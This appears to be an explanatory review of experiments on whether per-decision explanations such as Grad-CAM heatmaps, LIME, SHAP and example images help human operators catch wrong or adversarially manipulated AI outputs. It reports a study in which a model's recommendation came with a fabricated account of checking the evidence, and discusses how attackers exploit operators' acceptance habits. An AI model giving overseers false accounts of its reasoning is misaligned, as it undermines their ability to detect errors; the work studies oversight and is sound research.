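# Do explanations shown with each AI decision help operators reject manipulated outputs?

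## What the explanations show and how rejection is measured

A per-decision explanation is information an AI system displays with a single output to indicate why the model produced it. It may be a heatmap over a picture, a list of weighted features beside a diagnosis, or a reason written in sentences. Operators are people who accept or reject individual outputs as part of their job, such as clinicians and security analysts, and they may see an explanation with every case. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether these explanations help operators reject wrong or manipulated outputs.

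Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, used nearly the simplest form of the operator's task. Participants read a short definition of a label, such as "lorikeet", and looked at three sample pictures of that class. They then saw a photograph, the label an image classifier had given it and the classifier's confidence score. Some participants also saw a heatmap marking the areas that had counted most towards the label. Participants answered Yes or No to whether the label was correct. The correct answer for the "lorikeet" photograph was No, because the researchers had altered it to make the classifier, ResNet-34, mislabel it. They judged the changes too small to sway a person.

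### Heatmaps

One group in that experiment saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, then the standard kind of image classifier. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of grids called feature maps, and each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer because the patterns there resemble parts of objects and the maps still show roughly where those parts are.

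The network first computes a raw score for every class. Grad-CAM takes one class, normally the one on the label, and works backwards to find how much its score would change if each cell of each feature map grew slightly stronger. That rate of change is the gradient. Averaging the gradients over all the cells of a map gives the map a single weight:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

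Here *s* is the raw score for the label, *A^k* is the *k*-th feature map and *Z* is the number of cells in it. A large positive weight means that the pattern in that map pushes the score up. Grad-CAM then multiplies every map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and sets any negative total to zero:

$$\text{heatmap} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k A^k\right)$$

Software stretches the resulting grid to the size of the photograph and colours it. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had only 14 by 14 cells, so the warm-coloured patches are blurry.

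Setting negative totals to zero removes the areas that counted against the label, which an operator looking for a mistake might want to see. A more basic limit is that a heatmap shows where the evidence was but not what it was. Selvaraju and colleagues conceded that a map can locate the cat in a picture without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, treats this as a limit of saliency maps in general (a saliency map is any heatmap of this sort, whatever method produced it). A warm patch on a bird's head could equally mean that the network responded to the plumage or to an alteration in the same spot that no person can see.

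### Weighted features

A heatmap is one form of attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Two other methods produce attributions for almost any model, including those that work on text or tables of numbers.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise: words in a text, patches of similar pixels in a picture. It then makes thousands of variants by deleting words or greying out patches at random, and records the model's score for each variant. Finally it fits a small linear model *g* to those scores, choosing the one that keeps this sum low:

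$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here *f(z)* is the real model's score for variant *z*, and *π(z)* is a weight that shrinks as the variant differs more from the original input. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation, and a cap on the number of features keeps it short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu. The doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" counted for the prediction and "no fatigue" counted against it.

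They acknowledged that if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no list of patches can express that, since the tint is everywhere. They also acknowledged that no straight-line approximation will be faithful to a model whose behaviour bends sharply even close to the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting procedure introduces its own uncertainty, which a list of weights does not show.

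SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The starting point is a base value, the output one would expect knowing nothing about the case. Revealing the features one at a time moves the expected output towards the actual one, and each feature gets credit for the movement it causes. Because the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over all orders:

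$$\phi_i = \sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*M* is the number of features, *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. In an invented example, a fraud model gives payments an average score of 0.10 and gives one payment 0.70. Adding the country first raises the expected score to 0.30, and adding the hour then raises it to 0.70. In the other order, the hour raises it to 0.20 and the country raises it to 0.70. The country's share is the average of its two increases, 0.20 and 0.50, which is 0.35. The hour's share is the average of 0.40 and 0.10, which is 0.25. Adding both shares to the average score of 0.10 gives 0.70.

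Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of this additive kind adds up in that way, assigns zero to missing features, and never lowers a feature's share when its contribution grows. LIME with its usual settings can violate some of these conditions. But this attribution is hard to compute exactly, and the common approximations assume that features vary independently, which is false for features such as country and currency.

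The guarantee also covers only the model's output, not whether that output is correct. SHAP would divide up the 0.70 in the same way if the payment was honest. In an image example from Ribeiro and colleagues, Google's Inception network labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32 against 0.24 for the correct label, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this as a strength of the explanation, because showing that the wrong label was a reasonable mistake increases trust in the classifier. Someone choosing between classifiers may well agree, but the same explanation gives an operator whose job is to reject "electric guitar" a plausible reason to accept it.

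### Examples and written reasons

An example-based explanation shows training cases that the model treats as similar to the one at hand. For one group of participants, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the heatmap with the three training images nearest to the photograph, measured by distance in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-34. All three came from the class on the label. A photograph labelled "lorikeet" therefore appeared with three training pictures from the lorikeet class, even if it showed something else. Participants had to compare the pictures with the photograph themselves.

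Written explanations are produced differently from attributions, which software computes from a model's gradients or from its responses to many variants of an input. A language model generates its reason as text, the same way it generates its answer, and nothing in that process ties the reason to the computation behind the answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that such accounts need not reflect what a model did. For an experiment, they constructed an extreme case in which a recommendation for a restaurant that exceeded the customer's budget came with a step-by-step account of re-examining the budget evidence and confirming that the restaurant qualified. Unlike a heatmap, a written reason can specify which property mattered and why, but it can also be false.

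### How an output comes to be wrong

Operators see several kinds of wrong output, and an explanation may help with one kind but not another. The guitar example is an ordinary error, in which the model misclassified a single ambiguous case, and the low probability gave some warning of it.

Systematic bias produces similar errors across many cases, usually because of the training data. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) describe a screening tool whose data come from a dengue outbreak and which then overdiagnoses dengue. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network relied on faces and hairstyles, and misclassified several female doctors as nurses. Researchers found the pattern by examining heatmaps for many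 predictions. An operator looking at the heatmap for one picture sees a highlighted patch on a face, which may not seem unusual.

A natural adversarial image is an unaltered photograph that people identify easily but a classifier confidently mislabels. An adversarial image is an image that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it while people still see what it shows. The resulting label is a manipulated output, a term for any wrong output that someone caused deliberately.

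Manipulated outputs can come with high confidence. A classifier usually calculates its confidence score by converting the raw class scores into shares that add up to one and reporting the largest. The score measures how far one class is ahead of the others, not whether the input is genuine, so an alteration that pushes a wrong class far ahead also raises the confidence. Selvaraju and colleagues demonstrated this on VGG-16, an older network, with a photograph of a dog and a cat. Before the alteration, the network gave the dog's breed, boxer, a probability of 0.40. Afterwards, it gave "airliner" a probability of more than 0.9999 and boxer practically zero.

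(Grad-CAM could still find both animals in the altered picture when the researchers requested maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat". That is less reassuring than it sounds for an operator, who would see a map for "airliner".)

A rule that accepts every label above a set confidence level fails in such cases. Nguyen and colleagues found that the best cut-off for ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was 0.55. The airliner would pass any cut-off in use, and so would some unaltered photographs. Their hardest set included natural images that the network had mislabelled with a confidence of 0.8 or more. They chose these images by the network's confidence, not by how easy people found them, so not all would count as natural adversarial images.

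### What counts as a successful rejection

An output is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it, which makes four outcomes.

| | Operator rejects | Operator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Caught error | Overreliance |
| **Output is right** | Underreliance | Correct acceptance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both by telling right outputs from wrong ones and acting accordingly. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it, is one cause of overreliance.

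Some researchers use a narrower definition. In the scheme that von Felten and colleagues follow, participants first judge the case alone, and overreliance occurs only when someone who was right switches to the AI's wrong answer. The scheme excludes cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or thought the same independently. This measures reliance more cleanly, but the broad definition is more useful for oversight. An operator who sees the output at once makes no first judgement to compare with, and a manipulated output that gets through does damage regardless of what the operator would have thought alone.

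The most common measure in the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed is the accuracy of the final decisions, which 16 of them report. Accuracy depends heavily on how many outputs are wrong. ResNet-34 labels about 73% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, so a person who accepted every label would score about 73% and catch no errors. In the test set of Nguyen and colleagues, where a third of the labels were correct, the same person would score about 33%.

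Trust is an even worse measure of whether people reject wrong outputs. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies of explanations and found that researchers measured trust by questionnaire or by how often people agree with the model. Agreement rises whether people accept more right outputs or more wrong ones. Müller notes that heatmaps often raised the trust people reported without improving how well they and the AI performed together.

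Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight. Imagine that every output leaves the operator with an impression of how suspect it is. Wrong outputs look more suspect on average, but the two groups overlap, and the operator rejects whatever falls beyond a certain line. Discrimination is how far apart the groups lie. Acceptance tendency is where the operator draws the line. The measure of discrimination is *d′*:

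$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong outputs rejected}) - z(\text{share of right outputs rejected})$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A *d′* of zero means that the operator rejects right and wrong outputs equally often. A companion measure, *c*, describes where the operator draws the line between accepting and rejecting. It is minus one half of the sum of the same two *z* values, so a higher *c* means that the operator accepts more readily. Some papers use the opposite sign, such as *Beyond AI advice* (2026), where a negative value means that the person tends to accept. Anyone comparing studies therefore needs to check the signs first.

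A hypothetical example shows why the separation matters. A security analyst reviews 1,000 outputs without explanations, 900 of them right and 100 wrong, and then reviews a comparable batch with explanations.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections of wrong outputs | 69 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Rejections of right outputs | 279 of 900 (31%) | 144 of 900 (16%) |
| *d′* | 0.50 − (−0.50) ≈ 0.99 | 0.00 − (−0.99) ≈ 0.99 |
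| *c* | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 69.0% | 80.6% |

The analyst now accepts 806 outputs instead of 652, and accuracy has risen by almost twelve points. But *d′* has not changed, so the analyst is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, only more willing to accept them. The number of errors accepted has risen from 31 to 50. A report that gave only accuracy would make the explanation look successful despite this. The explanation would have helped if it had cut needless rejections to 16% while the analyst still caught 69 errors, which would have raised *d′* to about 1.49. To do that, it must supply a cue that differs between right and wrong outputs, or lead the operator to one, and the operator must notice the cue. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes noticing the relevant cues a precondition of successful monitoring.

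Displays can change how much evidence people need before they say yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of words. Compared with people who had no AI help, those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes (*c* was 0.19 lower), and those who also saw an explanation needed even less (*c* was 0.34 lower than with no AI help). Neither accuracy nor *d′* differed significantly. Participants were detecting a theme, not rejecting an AI's errors, so the result shows a shift in the evidence people required but is not direct evidence of overreliance.

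Explanations can also make overseers more likely to reject recommendations, including correct ones. Chen and colleagues had five language models oversee another model's recommendations. With longer accounts of the checking, error detection stayed near its maximum, but the most susceptible overseer rejected 96% of the correct recommendations, up from 58%. The study had no human overseers, and the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always visible.

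Readily accepting outputs can be reasonable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best rejection threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. In the example, right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one. If the stakes are equal, the analyst should reject an output only when the impression it gives is at least nine times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, which in practice means accepting nearly everything. If the stakes are nine times as high for a wrong output as for a right one, the threshold falls to one, the neutral point where the analyst started. An attacker changes both factors by secretly adding wrong outputs and choosing those with the most at stake. An operator whose habits suit ordinary traffic will then accept too much.

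Experiments often contain few wrong outputs, and a participant who catches all of them has a rejection rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half a case to the rejections and one to the total, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. With so few cases, a single participant's *d′* is still only a rough figure. An operator may also spot ordinary mistakes easily and miss manipulated outputs, or the reverse, and a *d′* that pools the two doesn't show the difference. To learn whether an explanation helps against manipulation, researchers have to report the rejection rate for manipulated outputs separately from the rate for ordinary mistakes, along with the rate for correct outputs.

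## The case that explanations expose a model's mistakes

Someone who sees a photograph of a barn will usually expect an image classifier to label it "barn". Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, call this belief projection. People who know nothing else about a model assume that it sees what they see, so they expect it to make no mistakes on images they find easy. ResNet-50, a deeper version of the network that Nguyen and colleagues used, labelled the barn photograph "flagpole". Its heatmap gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building. Anyone who knows what a barn looks like can tell that a weathervane is an odd basis for labelling the photograph, and so has a reason to suspect a mistake.

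If the argument is right, heatmaps should help most with adversarial images, which people find easy to classify, and should warn operators when the confidence score does not.

### Belief projection

Yang and colleagues tested the idea by showing 631 people photographs and asking them to predict which of two labels ResNet-50 had chosen for each. The network was wrong about two thirds of the photographs. Participants who saw no explanation predicted its choice correctly 85% of the time when it was right, but only 33% when it was wrong. We would expect roughly this result if people answered with the label they would have chosen themselves. The more familiar the categories were, the better people predicted the network's successes and the worse they predicted its mistakes. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which people similarly based their first estimates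 of an AI's behaviour on their own abilities.

When participants saw heatmaps combined with example images, they correctly predicted more of the network's mistakes (44%) but fewer of its successes (79%). Heatmaps also weakened the effect of familiarity, so they helped most with mistakes on familiar categories. Yang and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce belief projection. But if a prediction that the network erred counts as a rejection, participants' sensitivity (*d′* in signal detection theory) rose only from 0.60 to 0.65. They expected mistakes more often, but were hardly better at telling which photographs the network had got wrong.

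A follow-up put the argument into a formula. According to Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, a person starts with a belief about which label *c* the model will give image *x*, and revises it on seeing the heatmap *e*:

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)}$$

The term *P(c | x)* is the starting belief, which projection shifts towards the true label. The term *p(e | c, x)* measures how well the person thinks the heatmap fits label *c*. It is high when the heatmap resembles the areas the person would have marked to justify that label, and it falls exponentially as the two diverge. Suppose someone starts out 80% sure that the model will answer "barn" and gives "flagpole" the other 20%, and the heatmap fits "flagpole" six times as well. The weights are then 0.8 for "barn" and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for "flagpole",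 so the person raises the probability of "flagpole" to 60%. By the same formula, a heatmap can mislead if it covers the building, as the person would expect for "barn", because it then strengthens their belief that the model will answer "barn", which may be false.

To test the theory, the researchers asked one group of participants to outline the areas that mattered for each label and another group to predict the network's choices. The theory's forecasts correlated strongly with those predictions across images (rank correlation of 0.86) and were more accurate than forecasts based on the starting beliefs alone. This is good evidence about how people read heatmaps, but whether reading them that way leads to the right answer depends on the heatmaps.

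### The experiment with natural adversarial images

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, tested the argument on the images it should fit best. For each of 30 categories, they chose three photographs: an ordinary one that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, an ordinary one it had misclassified, and a natural adversarial image. They had to drop one of the misclassified ordinary photographs, which left 89 trials. Nobody had tampered with the photographs, so the model's mistakes were not manipulated outputs. They chose natural images partly because they expected artificial ones to contain distortions that people can detect.

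Participants again predicted which of two labels the network had given. When the network was wrong, the options were its label and the true one. For example, it labelled an accordion "vacuum" in an ordinary photograph and "breastplate" in a natural adversarial one. When the network was right, the options were the correct label and the category it most often confused with that label. The 160 participants were in four groups of 40, which saw no explanation, heatmaps, examples, or both heatmaps and examples. The examples were four training images, two for each label, which the researchers chose to lead a simulated learner to the network's answer.

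Folke and colleagues report their results as regression coefficients on a scale of log-odds. For any total *L* of the relevant coefficients, the probability that a typical participant predicts the label correctly is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

For an adversarial image without an explanation, *L* is −1.06, which gives 26%. Heatmaps add 1.01, so *L* becomes −0.05 and the probability 49%. For a correctly classified image, *L* is 3.58 without an explanation (97%) and 2.88 with heatmaps (95%). The full set looks like this:

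| Correct predictions of the network's label | No explanation | Heatmaps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial image, network wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Ordinary image, network wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Ordinary image, network right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

Heatmaps clearly changed what people expected. On adversarial images, they raised people's accuracy from about 25% to 49%, but guessing between the two options would do as well. Folke and colleagues report that heatmaps helped about four times as much as examples on these images, but the coefficients, 1.01 and 0.46, give a ratio of 2.2.

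Guessing would also give a score of 50% on the images the network had classified correctly, but people with heatmaps scored 95% on these, so they were not guessing throughout. If a predicted mistake again counts as a rejection, *d′* rises with heatmaps from about 1.3 to about 1.6 for adversarial images, and from about 1.3 to 1.5 for ordinary mistakes. These figures are rough, and Folke and colleagues did not test the difference. They suggest that heatmaps made people modestly better at telling mistakes from correct classifications, on top of a larger general shift towards expecting mistakes. With examples, *d′* for adversarial images falls to about 0.8. People who saw examples predicted more of the mistakes only because they doubted the network more in general, including when it was right.

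The two-point loss on correctly classified images would also matter more in practice, because real systems are usually right, while the model was wrong in two thirds of these trials. For 1,000 images, of which 50 were adversarial and the rest correctly classified, these probabilities imply that heatmaps would raise the number of mistakes a person correctly expected from 13 to 24, and the number of correct outputs the person wrongly doubted from about 26 to 50.

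In the 2022 follow-up, Yang and colleagues used the same 89 trials with new participants, 41 without heatmaps and 46 with them. Heatmaps improved predictions of the network's mistakes by about 14 percentage points and worsened predictions of its successes by about 3. The earlier effect therefore replicated, though it was smaller. Heatmaps made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 images. Folke and colleagues had found that heatmaps helped more with adversarial images than with ordinary mistakes, and they presumed that the network attends to stranger features in adversarial images. But Yang and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two in pilot work, and pooled them.

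A more serious problem is that the participants never saw the label the network had given. Folke and colleagues regard predicting that label as a prerequisite for effective oversight. It may be one for someone who must decide in advance which images to entrust to a model, but an operator who reviews outputs sees the label. If the label is "breastplate" and the picture shows an accordion, the operator can spot the mistake without knowing what the network attends to. Some of the information in the heatmaps would also be redundant. The software computed each heatmap for the label the network had chosen, so a highlighted weathervane hinted that the label was "flagpole", which the operator would already see on the screen.

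Heatmaps helped most with mistakes on familiar categories, and a person can reject those mistakes unaided once the label is visible. The argument therefore loses most of its force where the evidence for it is best. A busy operator might still accept "breastplate" without looking properly, and an odd heatmap might make them look. That is plausible, but Folke and colleagues did not test it. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the other 2021 experiment with adversarial images, did display the label.

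### Finding flaws in a model

Heatmaps have done better for examining a whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on wolves photographed in snow and huskies photographed without it, so it learned to detect snow. Seeing explanations of its mistakes made people trust it less. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a similar test with 242 participants but measured understanding instead of trust. In each of three sessions, people studied five pictures with the model's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new pictures without heatmaps. The model mislabeled half the pictures, so participants could not reliably predict its labels by naming the animal.

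By the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 84% of the labels correctly, against 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps. Another group studied heatmaps unrelated to the model and scored 61%, so the gain did not come from having something extra to look at. This is probably the best evidence that heatmaps can correct a false assumption about a model. But the flaw was unusually well suited to heatmaps because it was visible, had a location in the picture, and recurred across pictures.

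Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, deliberately built flawed classifiers to examine which flaws heatmaps reveal. They applied up to 15 attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. One classifier had learned from pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. It could sort empty backgrounds into the two classes with 97% accuracy. In a separate study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers, and looked at labels and heatmaps for pictures of dogs.

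| Flaw | Heatmaps | Quality testers |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds that gave away the label | Highlighted the background | Leaned against the model, though some still recommended it |
| Wrong labels on a tenth of the training images | Looked much as they did with correct labels | Rejected the model, mostly because of its predictions |
| Weights accidentally reset | Barely changed under several methods | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
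| Inputs unlike the training data | Could look normal | Did not recommend the model, because of its predictions |

The first row bears on the odd-region argument. Most testers noticed the odd region, saying that the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Yet their median ratings, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not" recommend) to 5 ("definitely"), were 2, 2 and 3 for the three heatmap methods, and the responses varied widely. They rejected the other flawed models more firmly, because seeing that the labels were wrong was reason enough. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be specific to dog breeds, and that people might rely less on the labels in a field they don't know.

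Those researchers knew which flaw they had planted, but an operator facing manipulated outputs usually doesn't know what the flaw is. The group's next study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), addressed this. The researchers trained models to rely on a hospital tag in X-rays of hands, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. Heatmaps highlighted the tag when the researchers looked for it in images that contained it, but they did not reliably reveal the blur. They also raised false alarms, marking the tag even for models that ignored it.

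The group then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some had been warned about possible giveaway signals. Without the warning, no method led people to reject the flawed models conclusively. The median rating was 3 out of 5 with heatmaps and 4 with no explanation. With the warning, the median was still 3 with heatmaps, and only a different technique, TCAV, lowered it to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a concept that the user names, such as stripes, influences a prediction, so it works only for someone who already has a suspicion to test.

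Heatmaps seem better for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a particular feature can collect images that contain it and compare their heatmaps. An operator with one case on the screen has no hypothesis to test and no other heatmaps to compare, and anyone manipulating an output has good reason to choose a feature that nobody is looking for.

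### Failures to predict errors

If odd heatmaps alert people to mistakes, heatmaps should generally help people predict a model's errors. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues found a small benefit overall in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Their 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, predicted whether a version of VGG-16 would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, they could study 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half the participants also saw heatmaps for those 12. People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly and people without them 55.1%, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.045).

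Even with heatmaps, participants still struggled to predict the network's errors, correctly predicting only 49% of false detections and 44% of missed animals. Across all groups, they expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, when it was right in 43%, which fits belief projection. Missed animals are a particular problem because the heatmap for a horse the network failed to detect usually highlights very little. The researchers did not fully balance the order of the pictures, so the figures for separate kinds of error are only indicative. Participants also did not see a heatmap for the picture they were judging, so they could not use an odd region to spot the error in that picture.

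In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told online workers that a classifier had mislabelled a photograph, gave them the correct label and asked them to pick the label the classifier had given from five options. Showing workers heatmaps for that photograph reduced the share of correct guesses from 81% to 73% in one experiment and from 73% to 63% in a second, more tightly controlled one. Heatmaps also reduced correct guesses for errors the researchers attributed to the background, such as a bathroom that led the classifier to answer "shower curtain", from 75% to 54% and from 59% to 41%. If heatmaps expose mistakes by highlighting odd regions, they should have helped with these errors. However, workers already knew that the classifier was wrong, so the experiments did not test whether heatmaps help people notice a mistake. Workers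 also saw five heatmaps at once, which may have confused them.

Colin and colleagues have an explanation for results like these. Besides wolves and huskies, they tested pictures of kit foxes and red foxes, which ResNet-50 often confused. On the foxes, none of six heatmap methods improved people's predictions. The heatmaps highlighted parts that look much alike in both species, so people could see where the evidence was but not what it was, which is the limit that Müller's review notes. When a heatmap highlights the snow behind a wolf, the location is enough to identify the evidence.

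Shen and Huang also suggested that existing heatmaps may not be good enough. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested this with an artificial "oracle" heatmap. People with some machine-learning experience did two tasks. In the first, they chose between a model that detected trains and buses and one that detected other vehicles because its training data was mislabelled. In the second, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer. For the first task, the researchers designed the oracle so that the difference between the two models' heatmaps always indicated the correct choice. For the second, it conveyed only the general pattern.

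People who had the oracle throughout scored 75.6% on the first task and 68.1% on the second, against 67.8% and 56.9% for people without any explanation. Neither difference was significant. But the study had only 43 participants in seven groups, about six to a group, so it could easily have missed real gains of 8 or 11 points and is weak evidence that ideal heatmaps are useless. Participants' written responses are more informative than the scores. People interpreted the oracle in widely differing ways, although it followed simple rules. Real heatmaps may also have drawn attention away from an easy pattern in the blurring task: when the model had found no train or bus, blurring never changed its answer. Five in six people without heatmaps mentioned this, but only one in eight of those with real ones did.

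Even an attentive reader can use heatmaps to catch errors only if odd heatmaps accompany errors more often than correct outputs. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this without human participants, using X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, and whether that separated a network's correct findings from its false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the heatmaps scored 0.48 and 0.52 for two networks at the hospital that supplied the training data, while the networks' own confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66. In Vietnam, one network's heatmaps improved to 0.62, but its confidence still scored higher. The measure is coarse, since a radiologist would look at which part of the chest the heatmap marked.

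## The case that explanations make people accept more of everything

An explanation beside an output gives an operator one more reason to accept it, whether the output is right or wrong. If that is the main effect, explanations make people more likely to accept any output without making them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, so people catch fewer mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known support for this claim. It reports experiments in which 1,626 online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

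Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations made people more accurate, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. Such gains are weak evidence that people catch errors, because people can become more accurate just by accepting more of everything, like the security analyst in the earlier example. If an AI is right in a share *q* of cases on a yes-or-no task, and people's acceptance of its right and wrong outputs rises by the same amount δ, their accuracy changes by (2*q* − 1)δ. Ten points more acceptance therefore raises accuracy by about seven points when the AI is right 87% of the time, and lowers it by about three points when the AI is right a third of the time.

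Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI and unaided people were about equally good. The AI got 42 of 50 reviews of each kind right, and 13 of 20 LSAT questions. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. In the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote a short supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, all in the same tone.

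People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% with highlights for the AI's answer. But on both the beer reviews and the LSAT, highlights or arguments for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right about five times as often as it was wrong on the reviews, so a one-point gain in people's accuracy when it was right was enough to offset a five-point loss when it was wrong.

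Book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer improved participants' accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most of those mistakes were easy for people to spot, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Manipulated outputs may be just as obvious, but operators seldom get such prompt feedback.

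The researchers also showed evidence for the alternative answer whenever the AI's confidence was below its median. People agreed less with the uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In each set of reviews, this rule covered seven of the AI's eight mistakes. A manipulated output with high confidence would appear with supporting evidence only, so the rule would offer much less protection against it.

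### Rejection of adversarial images

Those experiments did not include manipulated outputs, but a 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues did. In it, 320 lay participants accepted or rejected labels from ResNet-34. About half judged photographs of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the rest judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Each person judged 30 photographs. On average, a third had correct labels, a third had ordinary mistakes and a third were adversarial images. The researchers did not tell participants that some images were adversarial, and gave them no feedback after the practice questions.

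Each participant used one of five displays throughout. All five included the label and the confidence score, and one group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the parts of a picture that do most to raise the label's score
- a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most conspicuous object and has no access to the classifier
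- the three nearest training images from the class on the label

The heatmap of the conspicuous object was a control because it looked like an explanation but contained no information about why ResNet-34 chose the label.

The rejection rates for adversarial images follow from two accuracies that Nguyen and colleagues published, one for all images and one for unaltered images. As adversarial images made up a third of the total,

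$$\text{adversarial} = 3 \times \text{all} - 2 \times \text{unaltered}$$

For dogs with only the confidence score, this gives 3 × 61.71 − 2 × 58.33 = 68.5%. The same calculation for everyday images with nearest examples gives 75.06%, almost exactly the published 75.07%.

| Adversarial images rejected | Dogs | Everyday images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 68% | 71% |
| Grad-CAM | 65% | 70% |
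| Extremal Perturbation | 59% | 75% |
| Conspicuous object | 67% | 72% |
| Nearest examples | 58% | 75% |

No explanation improved on the confidence score alone for dog images. Extremal Perturbation and nearest examples each led people to accept about ten more adversarial images in every hundred. Each display had only about 300 to 350 decisions on adversarial images. If those decisions were independent, chance would rarely produce a ten-point gap, but could easily produce the four-point drop with Grad-CAM or the four-point gains on everyday images. In the researchers' own tests across all dog photographs, people with Extremal Perturbation or nearest examples were also significantly less accurate than people with confidence only, while people with Grad-CAM were not.

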